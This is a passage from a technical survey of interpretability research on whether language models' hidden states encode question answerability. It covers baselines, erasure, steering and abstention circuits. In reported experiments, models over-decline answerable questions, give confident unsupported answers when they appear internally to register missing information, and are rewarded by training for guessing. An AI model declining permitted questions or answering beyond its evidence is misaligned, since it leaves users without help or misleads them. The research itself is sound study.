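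A clearer test would pair answerable questions with similarly worded questions that nobody can answer, such as "Did it rain in Paris on 1 May 2020?" and the same question about a date in the distant future. A probe could still learn to detect future dates, so the dataset would need several kinds of pairs, with some kinds kept for testing.

### Conversations that become answerable

In a conversation, a request can start out incomplete and become answerable as the user adds information. Kamiński's team built 423 conversations in which a user reveals one requirement per turn, in random order. The tasks are solving school math problems, writing small Python functions, and writing sentences from data. In one math problem, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter of them, and sells the rest at $2 each. Until the user mentions the donation, a model might answer $144 instead of the correct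 $108.

The team labelled each of the 1,661 turns by whether the user had revealed enough to complete the task. In about a fifth of the conversations, the user reveals enough before the final turn, so a probe cannot succeed just by recognising the last turn. Eight of the researchers checked the conversations, and the team repaired or removed faulty ones.

When probes trained on single questions were applied to these turns, AUROC at the middle and late layers was 0.20 to 0.55 in three of the four models tested, so at some layers the probes tended to give higher missing-information scores to conversations that were already complete than to incomplete ones. The best results came from the first one or two layers, where the signal partly reflects surface features of the text. The probes also judged the information sufficient too early in 74% to 98% of conversations, by 1.3 to 2.3 turns on average.

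Probes trained on the conversations themselves did much better, but so did simpler methods. The table compares AUROCs over all turns with AUROCs calculated separately for the second, third and fourth turns:

| Predictor | All turns | Within one turn number |
|---|---|---|
| Single-question probe, best layer | 0.77–0.85 | 0.51–0.79 |
| Probe trained on conversations | 0.93–0.94 | 0.76–0.86 |
| Word counts from the user's turns | 0.91 | 0.79 |
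| Position relative to the conversation's full length | 0.93 | 0.70–0.88 |

Later turns are more often answerable, so any method that detects how far the conversation has progressed can score highly over all turns. Comparing only turns with the same number removes most of this advantage. The trained probes then average 0.79 to 0.81, about the same as the word-count classifier. Relative position still works well in this comparison because conversations have three to five turns, and a third turn is more likely to be complete if it is the last. A real system could not use relative position because it doesn't know in advance how long a conversation will be.

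The text that the probe reads also includes the model's own replies. Removing them raised the best AUROC of the single-question probe on Granite 4.1 8B from 0.789 to 0.829. A 384-token limit also cut off between 17% and 63% of replies, depending on the model. AUROC for the single-question probes differed by up to 0.15 between conversations with and without a truncated reply. The direction of the effect varied by model, and the effect is too small to explain the failure at the middle and late layers.

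A detector for these conversations therefore needs labelled conversation turns. With those, a word-count classifier that uses no hidden states works about as well as a probe.

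## What a high probe score shows about what the model knows

A word-count classifier never sees the language model. When it matches a probe, as it did on the conversations of Kamiński and colleagues, the probe's score reveals little about the model. Even a probe that beats every such classifier can support claims of very different strength:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The hidden state contains enough information to predict the label. | The probe beats chance on new examples and falls to chance when the labels are random. |
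| The model worked out the label, and the probe only read it off. | The same kind of probe does much worse on the text itself and on an untrained copy of the model. |
| The model represents answerability, not something that tends to accompany it. | The probe still works when the accompanying property is the same in both classes. |
| The model knows that the question is unanswerable. | The model's own behaviour depends on the information. |

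A probe may correctly flag "What architecture type came after Early Gothic?" as unanswerable because the model compared the question with the Norman paragraph and represented that the paragraph names no later style. But the probe may only have learned that unanswerable questions tend to ask about things the passage mentions once, which would produce the same score.

### Why decoding the label is not enough

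The model computes a hidden state from the prompt alone, so the hidden state cannot contain more information about the label than the prompt does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, express this with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(\text{label};\, h) \le I(\text{label};\, \text{prompt})$$

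In principle, the last prompt token's hidden state contains all the information in the prompt about answerability, even in an untrained network, if no two prompts give the same hidden state. That is a mild assumption for vectors of thousands of numbers.

The information can be easy or hard for a probe to extract. A linear probe that succeeds after training on 800 examples shows that extraction is easy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures this ease by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The count is low if a simple probe predicts the labels well, or if a probe learns to do so from few examples.

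Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe that learns a task and a representation that encodes it, and they recommend using the most accurate probe available. For answerability, though, a simple probe has a useful limitation. If $q_w$ and $c_w$ count how often word $w$ appears in the question and the context, a linear classifier on word counts computes

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_w \beta_w\,(q_w + c_w)$$

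A linear classifier over words cannot check whether a passage answers a particular question, because each word adds the same amount to the score whatever the other words are. A linear probe on a hidden state can't make that comparison either. If the probe separates minimal pairs, the network must have already combined information from the question and the passage. That is good evidence that the network did much of the comparison, although an untrained network also combines words, in random ways.

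### Random labels and untrained networks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a test of how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied part-of-speech tagging, where a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

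A linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and scored 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on tagging and 92.8% on the control task. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high tagging accuracy is weaker evidence about the representation.

A control task works when words recur across the training and test sets, because a probe can then memorise each word's random label. Most answerability prompts appear only once, so if each prompt gets its own random label, memorising those labels doesn't help the probe on the test set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes control tasks in this simpler form, as random labels on inputs, and takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

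A probe that scores well with the true labels and at chance with shuffled ones may still be detecting wording rather than answerability. With shuffled labels, the probes of Kamiński and colleagues had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52, and those of Huq and colleagues had an average accuracy of 0.332 on three labels, both close to chance. These results make it unlikely that a data-handling error produced the high scores. But a classifier that uses only word counts would also fall to chance with shuffled labels, so it would look highly selective on any dataset where the wording gives the label away. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore uses shuffled labels only to check that label and representation are associated, and adds a text-only classifier as a separate control.

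A closer equivalent of the original test needs something that recurs across examples. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat the shuffled-label control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

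SQuAD 2.0 would allow a similar test because it has several questions per paragraph. A researcher could give each paragraph a random label and split its questions between the training and test sets. The probe's test accuracy would show how well it recognises paragraphs, and how much of its score on the real labels that recognition could explain.

A probe might also succeed because the architecture preserves enough of the input, even if the model has learned nothing. Hewitt and Liang tested this by passing word vectors through a network with random weights. A linear probe on its output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for two layers of the trained model. Training added almost nothing because the word itself usually determines its part of speech. Training helped more with finding the word that each word is grammatically attached to, which depends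 more on context. The untrained network reached 79.9% on this task, compared with 89.7% and 84.5% for the trained layers.

An untrained copy of the model would keep every word of the prompt and mix the words through attention without any knowledge of language. If a probe for answerability did much better on the trained model than on this copy, the difference would have to come from training.

### A baseline that could not have succeeded

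Slobodkin and colleagues used a probe on the initial embedding as their baseline, and it scored far below a probe on the last layer. In part-of-speech tagging, this kind of baseline is hard to beat because the embedding represents the word being tagged. Pimentel and colleagues found that the language model BERT improved on fixed word vectors in only five of eleven languages.

In an answerability prompt, the probed token comes after the passage and question, and its initial embedding contains no information from either. Slobodkin and colleagues note that this embedding should not encode answerability. A probe that detected only the passage's topic would have beaten the initial-embedding baseline just as easily. The low baseline score shows that the signal comes from elsewhere in the prompt, but that would be true of any signal, including a shortcut.

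The baseline scores are also hard to explain. In Flan-T5, the decoder's start token has the same initial embedding for every prompt, so a classifier using that embedding would give every question the same label. Its F1 on SQuAD 2.0 would then be 0 or 66.7, but the reported score is 40.1. If the classifier instead used the embedding of the reply's first token, it should have scored highly under the abstain prompt, where that token often begins the word "unanswerable", but the reported score there is 40.0.

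A fairer baseline would use the whole input, for example the average embedding of all the prompt's tokens, or its word counts.

### Baselines that see only the text

The usual text-only baseline is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are word counts with less weight on common words. Kamiński et al. and Huq et al. both used it. Wagner's *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used plain word counts for SelfAware and CREPE, two datasets without passages.

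| Dataset and study | Measure | Chance | Text only | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue minimal pairs, Kamiński and colleagues | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.48 | About 0.92 or higher |
| Three-label benchmark, Huq and colleagues | Accuracy | 0.33 | 0.356 | 0.69–0.91 |
| SelfAware, Kamiński and colleagues | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.94 | About 0.995 |
| SelfAware, Wagner | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.97–0.99 |
| CREPE, Wagner | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.69–0.73 |

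A probe score of 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware is weak evidence of what the model knows, because the wording of the questions largely indicates whether they are answerable.

On the maths and passage datasets, the text-only classifier trailed the probes of Kamiński and colleagues by 44 to 72 AUROC points. The upper end of that range exaggerates the probes' lead, because the text-only classifier scored only 0.24 on SUM, the maths dataset of slightly edited pairs, where guessing would score 0.5. This probably happened because the training problem most similar to a test problem was often the other member of its pair, which has the opposite label. The best probe result on SUM is about 46 points better than guessing.

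The lower end is more informative. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a gap of at least 44 points means that the word-count baseline scored at most 0.56 on SQuAD 2.0. It got little help from the negations and antonyms in the unanswerable questions. But it had fewer than 600 training examples, too few to learn many rare words separately. If the model represents "never", "not" and "no longer" similarly, a probe could learn to detect negation from the same examples and use a shortcut that the baseline missed.

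A high probe score could also still reflect topical overlap between question and passage, even when a linear classifier on word counts scores near chance, because overlap depends on pairs of matching words, which that classifier cannot represent. Huq and colleagues added a baseline that processes the texts together, a DeBERTa model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It scored 0.369, but they did not train it on their own labels, and doing so might raise its score considerably.

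*Structured but Silent* (2026) provides a stronger text-only test, using 220 requests with misleading wording to test whether probes can identify the capabilities a request requires. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79.1% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used word sequences or sentence embeddings. A similar test for answerability could include many answerable questions that contain "never" and unanswerable ones without negation.

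The strongest baseline in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses the subject area and an annotator's estimate of each question's difficulty. According to the paper, a probe's lead of one or two points over the baseline means little, because the probe's score is the best from 29 layers, while the baseline's is the best from only four versions.

### Removing what the words predict

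Lexical residualisation takes word information out of the hidden states and tests what remains. Kamiński and colleagues used TF-IDF features for this:

1. Represent each text by its TF-IDF features $x$.
2. On the training examples, fit a linear map $B$ that predicts the hidden state from $x$.
3. Subtract the prediction from each hidden state: $r = h - Bx$.
4. Train and test the probe on the remainders $r$.

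Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state averages 3 for questions that contain "why" and 1 for the rest. Subtracting each group's average changes a value of 3.4 for a "why" question to 0.4, and a value of 0.7 for another question to −0.3. The probe can then no longer use the average difference between the two groups.

On SelfAware, AUROC after this step was 0.81 to 0.92. The two classes were still separable among the questions that the word-count classifier got wrong, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. So the hidden states contain information beyond individual words.

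That remainder may reflect sentence structure, style or topical overlap rather than answerability, because the method removes only what a linear function of word counts can predict. The method can also remove part of any real answerability signal. This happens, for example, if nearly all "why" questions in a dataset are unanswerable and the effect of "why" is subtracted. A dataset with matched wording avoids both problems.

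### Other properties that accompany answerability

Even with matched wording, several properties of a question and its passage could explain a high score. The passage may be on the wrong topic. It may contain no name, date or place of the type the question asks for. The question may be hard, so that the model is unsure of any answer. Or the model may be leaning towards abstaining for reasons unrelated to the passage, for example because the question concerns a medical dose. The table shows which of these each dataset leaves open:

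| Rival explanation | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue minimal pairs | Huq and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | Open | Open | Excluded | Excluded |
| Topical overlap | Mostly excluded | Reduced | Reduced | Open |
| Entity of the right type | Mostly excluded | Open | Open | Open |
| Difficulty of the question itself | Open | Open | Excluded | Excluded |
| Uncertainty about the answer | Open | Open | Open | Open |
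| Leaning towards abstaining | Open | Open | Open | Open |

SQuAD 2.0 controls best for topic and entity type, because its paragraphs are on topic and contain plausible wrong answers. MuSiQue's minimal pairs control best for the question itself. If a probe did well on both datasets using the same direction, the result would be hard to explain by either dataset's weaknesses. Successful transfer between the two is therefore better evidence for a representation of answerability than a higher score on either one.

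Uncertainty is harder to exclude, because removing the evidence for an answer usually makes the model less certain. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, measured how concentrated a model's possible answers are:

$$C = \sum_a m(a)^2$$

Here $m(a)$ is the total probability of all replies that give answer $a$, and $C$ is the chance that two sampled replies give the same answer. If a model answers "Early Gothic" 90% of the time and gives one other answer 10% of the time, $C$ is 0.82. If it splits its replies 40%, 30% and 30% among three answers, $C$ is 0.34. Across four models and three datasets, a linear probe at the last prompt token predicted $C$ before the model replied, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.75.

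Most answerability probes read the same token, so a probe could score well by detecting that the answers are spread out. Yu and colleagues' datasets did not test answerability, so their results show only that this signal is available.

Their experiments on correctness show that a probe can easily learn such a signal instead of its label. To tell correct answers from wrong ones, they trained one group of probes on pairs in which the model preferred the correct answer, and another on pairs in which it preferred the wrong one. The labels meant the same thing in both cases. On new questions, the first group picked correct answers more often than a simple baseline based on the model's probabilities, and the second group did so less often. An equivalent test for answerability would train a probe only on questions where the label and the model's behaviour disagree.

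Slobodkin and colleagues projected the last layer's hidden states onto three dimensions and found that unanswerable questions the model had answered anyway lay between the answerable ones and those it had declined. They take this as a sign of the model's uncertainty, but we would also expect it if the hidden states tracked how close the model was to abstaining. Comparing questions on which the model is equally likely to abstain would help separate its tendency to abstain from answerability.

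### An answerable question can still get a wrong answer

Wagner tested directly whether answerability and correctness are the same signal. Five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from SelfAware, and each question went into one of three groups: answerable and answered correctly, answerable but answered wrongly, or unanswerable. He compared a probe at the last prompt token with the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities of its reply tokens. These are the average scores for Gemma 2 2B, in standardised units:

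| Score | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the reply | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability probe | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, but wrong answers and unanswerable questions get similar confidence scores. The probe's scores are nearly the same for correct and wrong answers and differ for unanswerable questions. The pattern was much the same in the other models. A classifier trained on the confidence measures predicted answerability with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67.

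A high answerability score doesn't mean the model will answer correctly. The models answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly, so even a perfect answerability filter would have let through more wrong answers than right ones. A separate probe trained to predict whether the answer would be correct reached an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.88, with the best results in the larger models, so the hidden states carry some information about correctness as well as answerability.

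The probe might score correctly and wrongly answered questions alike only because its training labels count both as answerable. Wagner tested this by training a direction on data that included no wrongly answered questions. The direction still separated wrongly answered questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, and from correctly answered ones with an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70. But a direction that detected only the trivia style of SelfAware's answerable questions would give the same result.

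Testing a probe on questions unlike those it was trained on reduces the influence of style. A probe trained on SelfAware reached an AUROC of 0.76 on factual questions about real and invented countries. These questions share neither vocabulary nor genre with SelfAware's philosophical questions. The test covered only Gemma 2 2B, and the model's own confidence had a higher AUROC, 0.90.

CREPE is the more demanding test because its questions with true and false premises come from the same forum. Logistic regression on the hidden states fell to between 0.69 and 0.73, and the difference of means reached 0.74 to 0.78. Both beat the word-count score of 0.59, while confidence was close to chance at 0.50 to 0.58. So something beyond wording and confidence separates the classes, but much less clearly than the SelfAware scores suggest. The SelfAware probe reached 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, which suggests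 the two datasets share part of the signal.

### "The model knows but does not say"

Slobodkin and colleagues interpret their results as showing that models encode answerability even when they give an unsupported answer. The best support is that Flan-T5 declined unanswerable questions much more often under the abstain prompt than under the plain one. The extra sentence in the abstain prompt contained no information about any particular passage, so the model must already have been able to tell many of the unanswerable questions from answerable ones. In this limited sense, it is reasonable to say the model knew something that it left out of its replies to the plain prompt.

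The more cautious reading of a high probe score is that a supervised classifier found usable information in the hidden states. A cardiologist can diagnose a heart condition from a recording of a patient's pulse even if the patient doesn't know about it. Likewise, a probe learns from hundreds of labels which differences between hidden states separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but the model may never use those differences in the same way.

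The CREPE results fit the cautious reading better. When Wagner asked the models directly whether a question rested on a false premise, their answers had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.67 in four models and 0.43 in the fifth. The difference-of-means direction did better in every model. A better prompt, or one with labelled examples, might narrow the gap, but so far the evidence doesn't show that the models can act on the distinction present in their hidden states.

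The correct reading can therefore differ between datasets and models. Both readings predict a high score, so more accurate probes would not show which is right. That requires evidence about behaviour, such as whether removing the information changes the model's reply. Kamiński and colleagues did not run such a test, and they limit their conclusions to what a probe can decode.

### What a low score does not show

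A probe can score low even when the hidden state contains the information. The probe may use the wrong layer or token, or its training data may have too few examples or wrong labels.

The probe may also have been too simple, for example if questions with false premises and questions with missing information lie on opposite sides of the answerable ones. Huq and colleagues found that replacing logistic regression with a small neural network raised validation accuracy by 0.10 on OLMo-2-1B, from 0.73 to 0.83, but by only 0.01 on two larger models. The smaller model may encode part of the signal nonlinearly. The neural network may also have computed part of the signal that the larger models compute themselves, and a control task would help show how much the network can learn on its own.

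A probe can fail on one model because it learned its direction from another. Huq and colleagues transferred probes between four versions of OLMo-2-1B. The probes worked across the three further-trained versions but failed when transferred to or from the base version. However, a probe trained on the base version itself reached 0.75, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for the others, so the base version contains nearly as much linearly readable information, probably along a different direction. This counts against the researchers' conclusion that further training introduced a linear representation that the base version lacks.

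## Whether the model uses the signal when it replies

A probe can detect a difference between hidden states that has no effect on the reply. At the last layer, leaving out normalisation, the model's preference for abstaining is a dot product:

$$\text{preference for abstaining} = (u_{\text{abstain}} - u_{\text{answer}}) \cdot h + \text{constant}$$

Here $u_{\text{abstain}}$ and $u_{\text{answer}}$ are the vectors used to score an abstaining first token and an answering one. Suppose the constant is zero and the hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 1 for unanswerable questions and −1 for answerable ones, and the second is always −2. If $u_{\text{abstain}} - u_{\text{answer}}$ is (0, 1), the preference is −2 for every question, so the model always answers, even though a probe on the first coordinate would classify every question correctly. If the difference is (0.5, 1), the preference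 is −1.5 for unanswerable questions and −2.5 for answerable ones. The signal now affects the probabilities, but the model still always answers.

A probe score can't show whether the signal has no effect on the reply or has an effect that other influences outweigh. Researchers therefore change the hidden state and check whether the reply changes.

### Erasing the information

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived a formula that removes the linearly readable information about a label. For two classes it reduces to

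$$r(h) = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - m)}{w \cdot v}\, v$$

where $m$ is the mean of all the hidden states and, as before, $v$ is the difference of class means and $w$ is the direction corrected for spread. In the earlier two-dimensional example, $v$ is (2, 1), $w$ is (0.5, 4) and $m$ is (1, 0.5). The formula moves both class means, (0, 0) and (2, 1), to (1, 0.5), and moves the new question from (1.5, 0.2) to (1.88, 0.39).

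Belrose and colleagues proved that once the class means are equal, no linear classifier has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. Of all the linear maps with an offset that make the class means equal, theirs changes the hidden states least, measured by mean squared distance.

The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. In the earlier example, where two kinds of unanswerable question lie on opposite sides of the answerable ones, the class means are already equal. The formula therefore changes nothing, and a small network still separates the classes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can keep an AUROC above chance. For example, if every answerable question scores 0, while a quarter of the unanswerable ones score −3 and the rest score 1, both class means are 0 but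 the AUROC is 0.75.

Slobodkin and colleagues fitted the formula to Flan-UL2's last-layer hidden states on SQuAD 2.0 with a plain prompt. They applied it only when the model generated its first token:

| Measure, in percent | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for the unanswerable class | 50.1 | 31.2 |
| The same, if any of three candidate replies abstains | 65.4 | 32.7 |
| Exactly correct replies to answerable questions | 87.1 | 82.0 |

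The other reported figures imply that abstention on unanswerable questions fell from about 33% to 18%, and that the model declined almost no answerable questions before or after erasure. The drop from 87.1 to 82.0 must therefore come from changes to the answers. Many of these changes were probably small, because word overlap with the correct answers fell only from 94.1 to 91.8, but they show that erasure affected more than abstention. Erasing a random direction would show how much of each drop comes from any disturbance to the hidden state, rather than from removing this particular direction.

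The choice of layer also limits what the result shows. At the last layer, the class means differ partly because the model is already more likely to begin an abstention on some unanswerable questions. Erasing that difference would reduce abstention even if the direction reflected only the upcoming word. Erasing at a middle layer would be a stronger test, but attention could then bring the erased information back from other tokens. Belrose and colleagues address this problem by erasing the information at every layer in turn.

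### Adding the direction

With the abstain prompt, Lavi and colleagues tested the opposite change by adding their direction to the hidden state. At the largest strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones on average. Subtracting the direction at the same strength lowered abstention to 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively.

The direction clearly controls abstaining, but this doesn't show that the model uses it to judge the passage. A model that represented every passage as insufficient would abstain on answerable questions, but so would one that had only become more likely to write "unanswerable". The prompt offered that word, and the researchers had selected the direction for its effect on the word's first token. They also measured abstention on the same validation examples they had used to select the direction, although selection alone could hardly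 produce such a large effect.

Yes-or-no questions could help distinguish between the two explanations. A researcher could ask "Is the answer missing from the passage?" and, in another run, "Does the passage contain the answer?" If the direction represents insufficient evidence, adding it should push the first reply towards "yes" and the second towards "no". If it only promotes the word "unanswerable", adding it should have little effect on either reply.

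Steering adds the same vector to every hidden state, which leaves the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions intact. It therefore shows only that the reply is sensitive to the direction. Erasure removes the differences that normally occur along the direction, which tests whether they affect the reply.

Large additions can also break a model's output. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, mainly study maths and code questions that violate a formal rule, but they also test pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0. In Mistral 7B, the largest addition seemed to turn answers into abstentions 34 percentage points more often than a random direction did. When they excluded garbled replies, the difference fell to 4 points. Across four models, the best results on SQuAD 2.0 were 4 to 24 points above the random direction. They could not measure whether steering turns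 abstentions into answers, because the models almost never abstained on these unanswerable questions without steering.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) finds separate directions for ambiguous questions, gaps in the model's knowledge and safety risks. Steering along any one of them also changes abstention in the other two cases, so we can't tell from an increase in abstention which reason for abstaining the direction represents.

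A direction that works well for detection does not always work well for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares the two uses by transferring directions between models. On factual questions, a transferred probe kept 89% to 96% of its advantage over guessing, while a transferred steering vector had only 30% to 79% of the effect of the target model's own vector.

Huq and colleagues found a similar difference between components. Hidden states usually gave the best probes, but steering worked mainly through feedforward outputs. Their steering test had 40 items with insufficient documents, 40 with conflicting ones and none with sufficient documents, so it could not show how often steering made a model decline a question it should have answered. They excluded the base model Llama-3.2-3B, despite its accurate probe, because it answered every question with or without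 steering.

### Copying a hidden state from another prompt

Patching replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with one from a different prompt. Huq and colleagues did this for 100 pairs of items with different labels, at the layer where their probe worked best. They then checked whether probes at that layer and later ones predicted the label of the item the new hidden state came from.

In instruction-tuned models, the probes did so in more than 70% of cases when a hidden state from an item with insufficient or conflicting documents replaced one from an item with sufficient documents. The reverse replacement had a smaller effect, though still above chance.

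This is weak evidence that the model uses the signal. The copied vector stays in every later hidden state unless later layers cancel it, so probes at those layers could detect the copied label even if the label never influenced the reply.

The researchers also compared the replies that the models generated with and without patching. In 63% to 83% of cases, at least 30% of the distinct words in the two replies appeared in only one of them. At most 1% of the replies were garbled. As a control, the researchers patched between items with the same label. A measure of semantic similarity was 0.47 to 0.93 higher for pairs with different labels than for these controls.

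So the copied hidden states influence replies. But besides any judgement about the documents, a full hidden state contains the subject of the question and the likely first word of the answer. A reply can also change greatly without becoming an abstention. Huq and colleagues therefore conclude that the signal can influence the text but does not fully explain it.

A more specific test would use minimal pairs and copy only the component along the answerability direction. The researcher would then count how many answers become abstentions and vice versa.

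### The commit-abstain margin

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the model's preference just before its first reply token. They collected 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Insufficient", and defined the margin as

$$\Delta = \max_{t\, \notin\, \text{abstain}} z_t - \max_{t\, \in\, \text{abstain}} z_t$$

where $z_t$ is the score the model gives token $t$ before the softmax. A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases.

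Nguyen and colleagues tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three datasets. The margin had an AUROC above chance in all 30 combinations, from 0.640 to 0.913, with a mean of 0.811. Yet the models were still set to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions. Averaging the results for each dataset over the ten models shows that they also made the opposite error:

| Dataset | AUROC of the margin | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
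|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |
| KUQ (no passages) | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |

On MuSiQue, the models declined answerable questions about four times as often as they answered unanswerable ones, which a general tendency to answer can't explain.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the components responsible for the margin, which is the sum of contributions from every attention head and feedforward step, plus a fixed part. They gave each candidate component a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its output, and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In separate runs, they added a penalty that pushed all the gates open and one that pushed them all closed. The circuit consists of the components whose gates did not move where the penalty pushed them.

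These made up 2.0% to 11.8% of all components, with a median of 5.2%. On average, about three quarters were attention heads and one quarter were feedforward steps.

The paper calls a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. These names can mislead, because the label depends on how a component's contribution differs between the two classes of question. In the paper's example, a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones counts as abstention-promoting, although it pushes the model towards answering on both.

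Removing components makes their roles clearer:

| Components removed | Change in AUROC | Abstention became an answer | Answer became an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment-promoting | −0.17 | 31.7% | 3.4% |
| Abstention-promoting | −0.03 | 17.1% | 7.8% |

Removing the same number of random components, as a control for the commitment-promoting group, lowered AUROC by only 0.069, so that group seems to carry much of the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions. The models answered more often without the group, the opposite of what its name suggests.

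According to Nguyen and colleagues, support for answering builds up in earlier layers, and later components often correct it too weakly. Consistent with this account, the running total of the contributions on unanswerable questions rises through the first 80% of the layers, whether the model ends up answering or abstaining. It then drops sharply when the model abstains, but keeps rising for a while when the model answers.

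### A biased threshold

The models could separate answerable from unanswerable questions reasonably well and still give wrong replies if the margin were too high or too low overall. The opposite errors on SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue fit this explanation, as does an experiment in which Nguyen and colleagues amplified the abstention-promoting components up to threefold. The share of unanswerable questions answered fell from 0.296 to 0.197, but the share of answerable questions declined rose from 0.320 to 0.415. The sum of the two rates barely changed, as would happen if the amplification had moved a threshold.

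However, a better threshold would not remove most of the errors, which on average occur because the margins for answerable and unanswerable questions overlap. If the margins in each class follow normal distributions with the same spread, the best threshold for each model would raise average accuracy from 74% to about 78% on MuSiQue and from 70% to about 72% on SQuAD 2.0. Some models would gain much more. For example, Llama 3.1 8B declined 74% of the answerable MuSiQue questions, and its accuracy on that dataset would rise from 62% to about 79%.

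The threshold matters more in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), which studies yes/no replies. A model with 0.6 billion parameters always replied "yes", so its replies scored 0.5, no better than guessing. The difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.887, and a probe reached 0.964. The output scores therefore contained most of the information missing from the replies, but the prompt had shifted those scores far above the threshold. Fitting a single correction to the threshold fixed much of the problem. It did not help when the model had to answer with arbitrary symbols, because the model failed to connect the symbols with their meanings.

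*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe identified hazardous medical cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model detected 45.1% of the hazards in its replies. The paper describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points, but subtracting the two numbers is not meaningful because only the detection rate depends on a threshold. With a strict enough threshold, a probe with this AUROC could also detect only 45% of the hazards.

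### Training that rewards answers

Training could be one cause of a biased threshold. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while wrong answers and abstentions earn nothing. If the model has a probability $p$ of being correct, answering earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is never worse. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, answering pays only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

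If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should abstain unless it is more likely right than wrong. Nguyen and colleagues cite Kalai and others for the claim that existing training and evaluation tend to reward guessing.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) gives a similar explanation for models that answer questions about images. Their hidden states in the later layers separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but the models often answer both. The paper attributes this to training that favours helpful, substantive replies. Training the hidden states alone did not overcome the tendency to answer.

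The high rate of declined questions on MuSiQue counts against a simple version of this explanation. Training may instead have taught the models to answer some kinds of question too readily and to decline others too readily. One could test this directly by training copies of the same model with different penalties for wrong answers, then comparing their margins and probe scores. If the penalty changed how often the models declined to answer but left the probe scores the same, the training explanation would be much stronger.

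### Separate directions for recognising and refusing

A model might also represent a problem with a question along one direction and control refusals along another. Du and Hu tested this with questions such as "What is the value of cot(−540°)?", which is undefined. These questions are flawed in themselves, so the result may not apply to questions that are unanswerable only because the context lacks the right passage.

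In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction separated flawed questions from sound ones with a mean AUROC of 0.939. Its average cosine with the direction for refusing harmful requests was 0.087 (an angle of 85 degrees). This low value is not very surprising, since there is no obvious reason for a model to treat a question about an undefined cotangent like a harmful request.

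In a second, more relevant comparison, Du and Hu computed another direction from the flawed questions alone. This behaviour direction is the difference in activations between questions where the model pointed out the problem and questions where it answered anyway. Its average cosine with the recognition direction was 0.40, an angle of 66 degrees, so recognising a flaw and acting on it overlap only partly.

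An angle alone can't show that two directions are disconnected, because later layers can convert a signal along one direction into an effect along another. Du and Hu's own steering results suggest such a connection. In 10 of 16 tests on maths and code, moving hidden states along the recognition direction changed the models' behaviour 33 to 52 percentage points more often than moving them along a random direction.

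Instruction tuning does not seem to have created the separation between recognition and safety refusal. In six pairs of models, the cosine between the two was already low before instruction tuning and rose by only 0.037 on average afterwards. Du and Hu could not make the same comparison for the behaviour direction, because measuring that direction requires a model that already follows instructions.

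### Reasoning models and questions without passages

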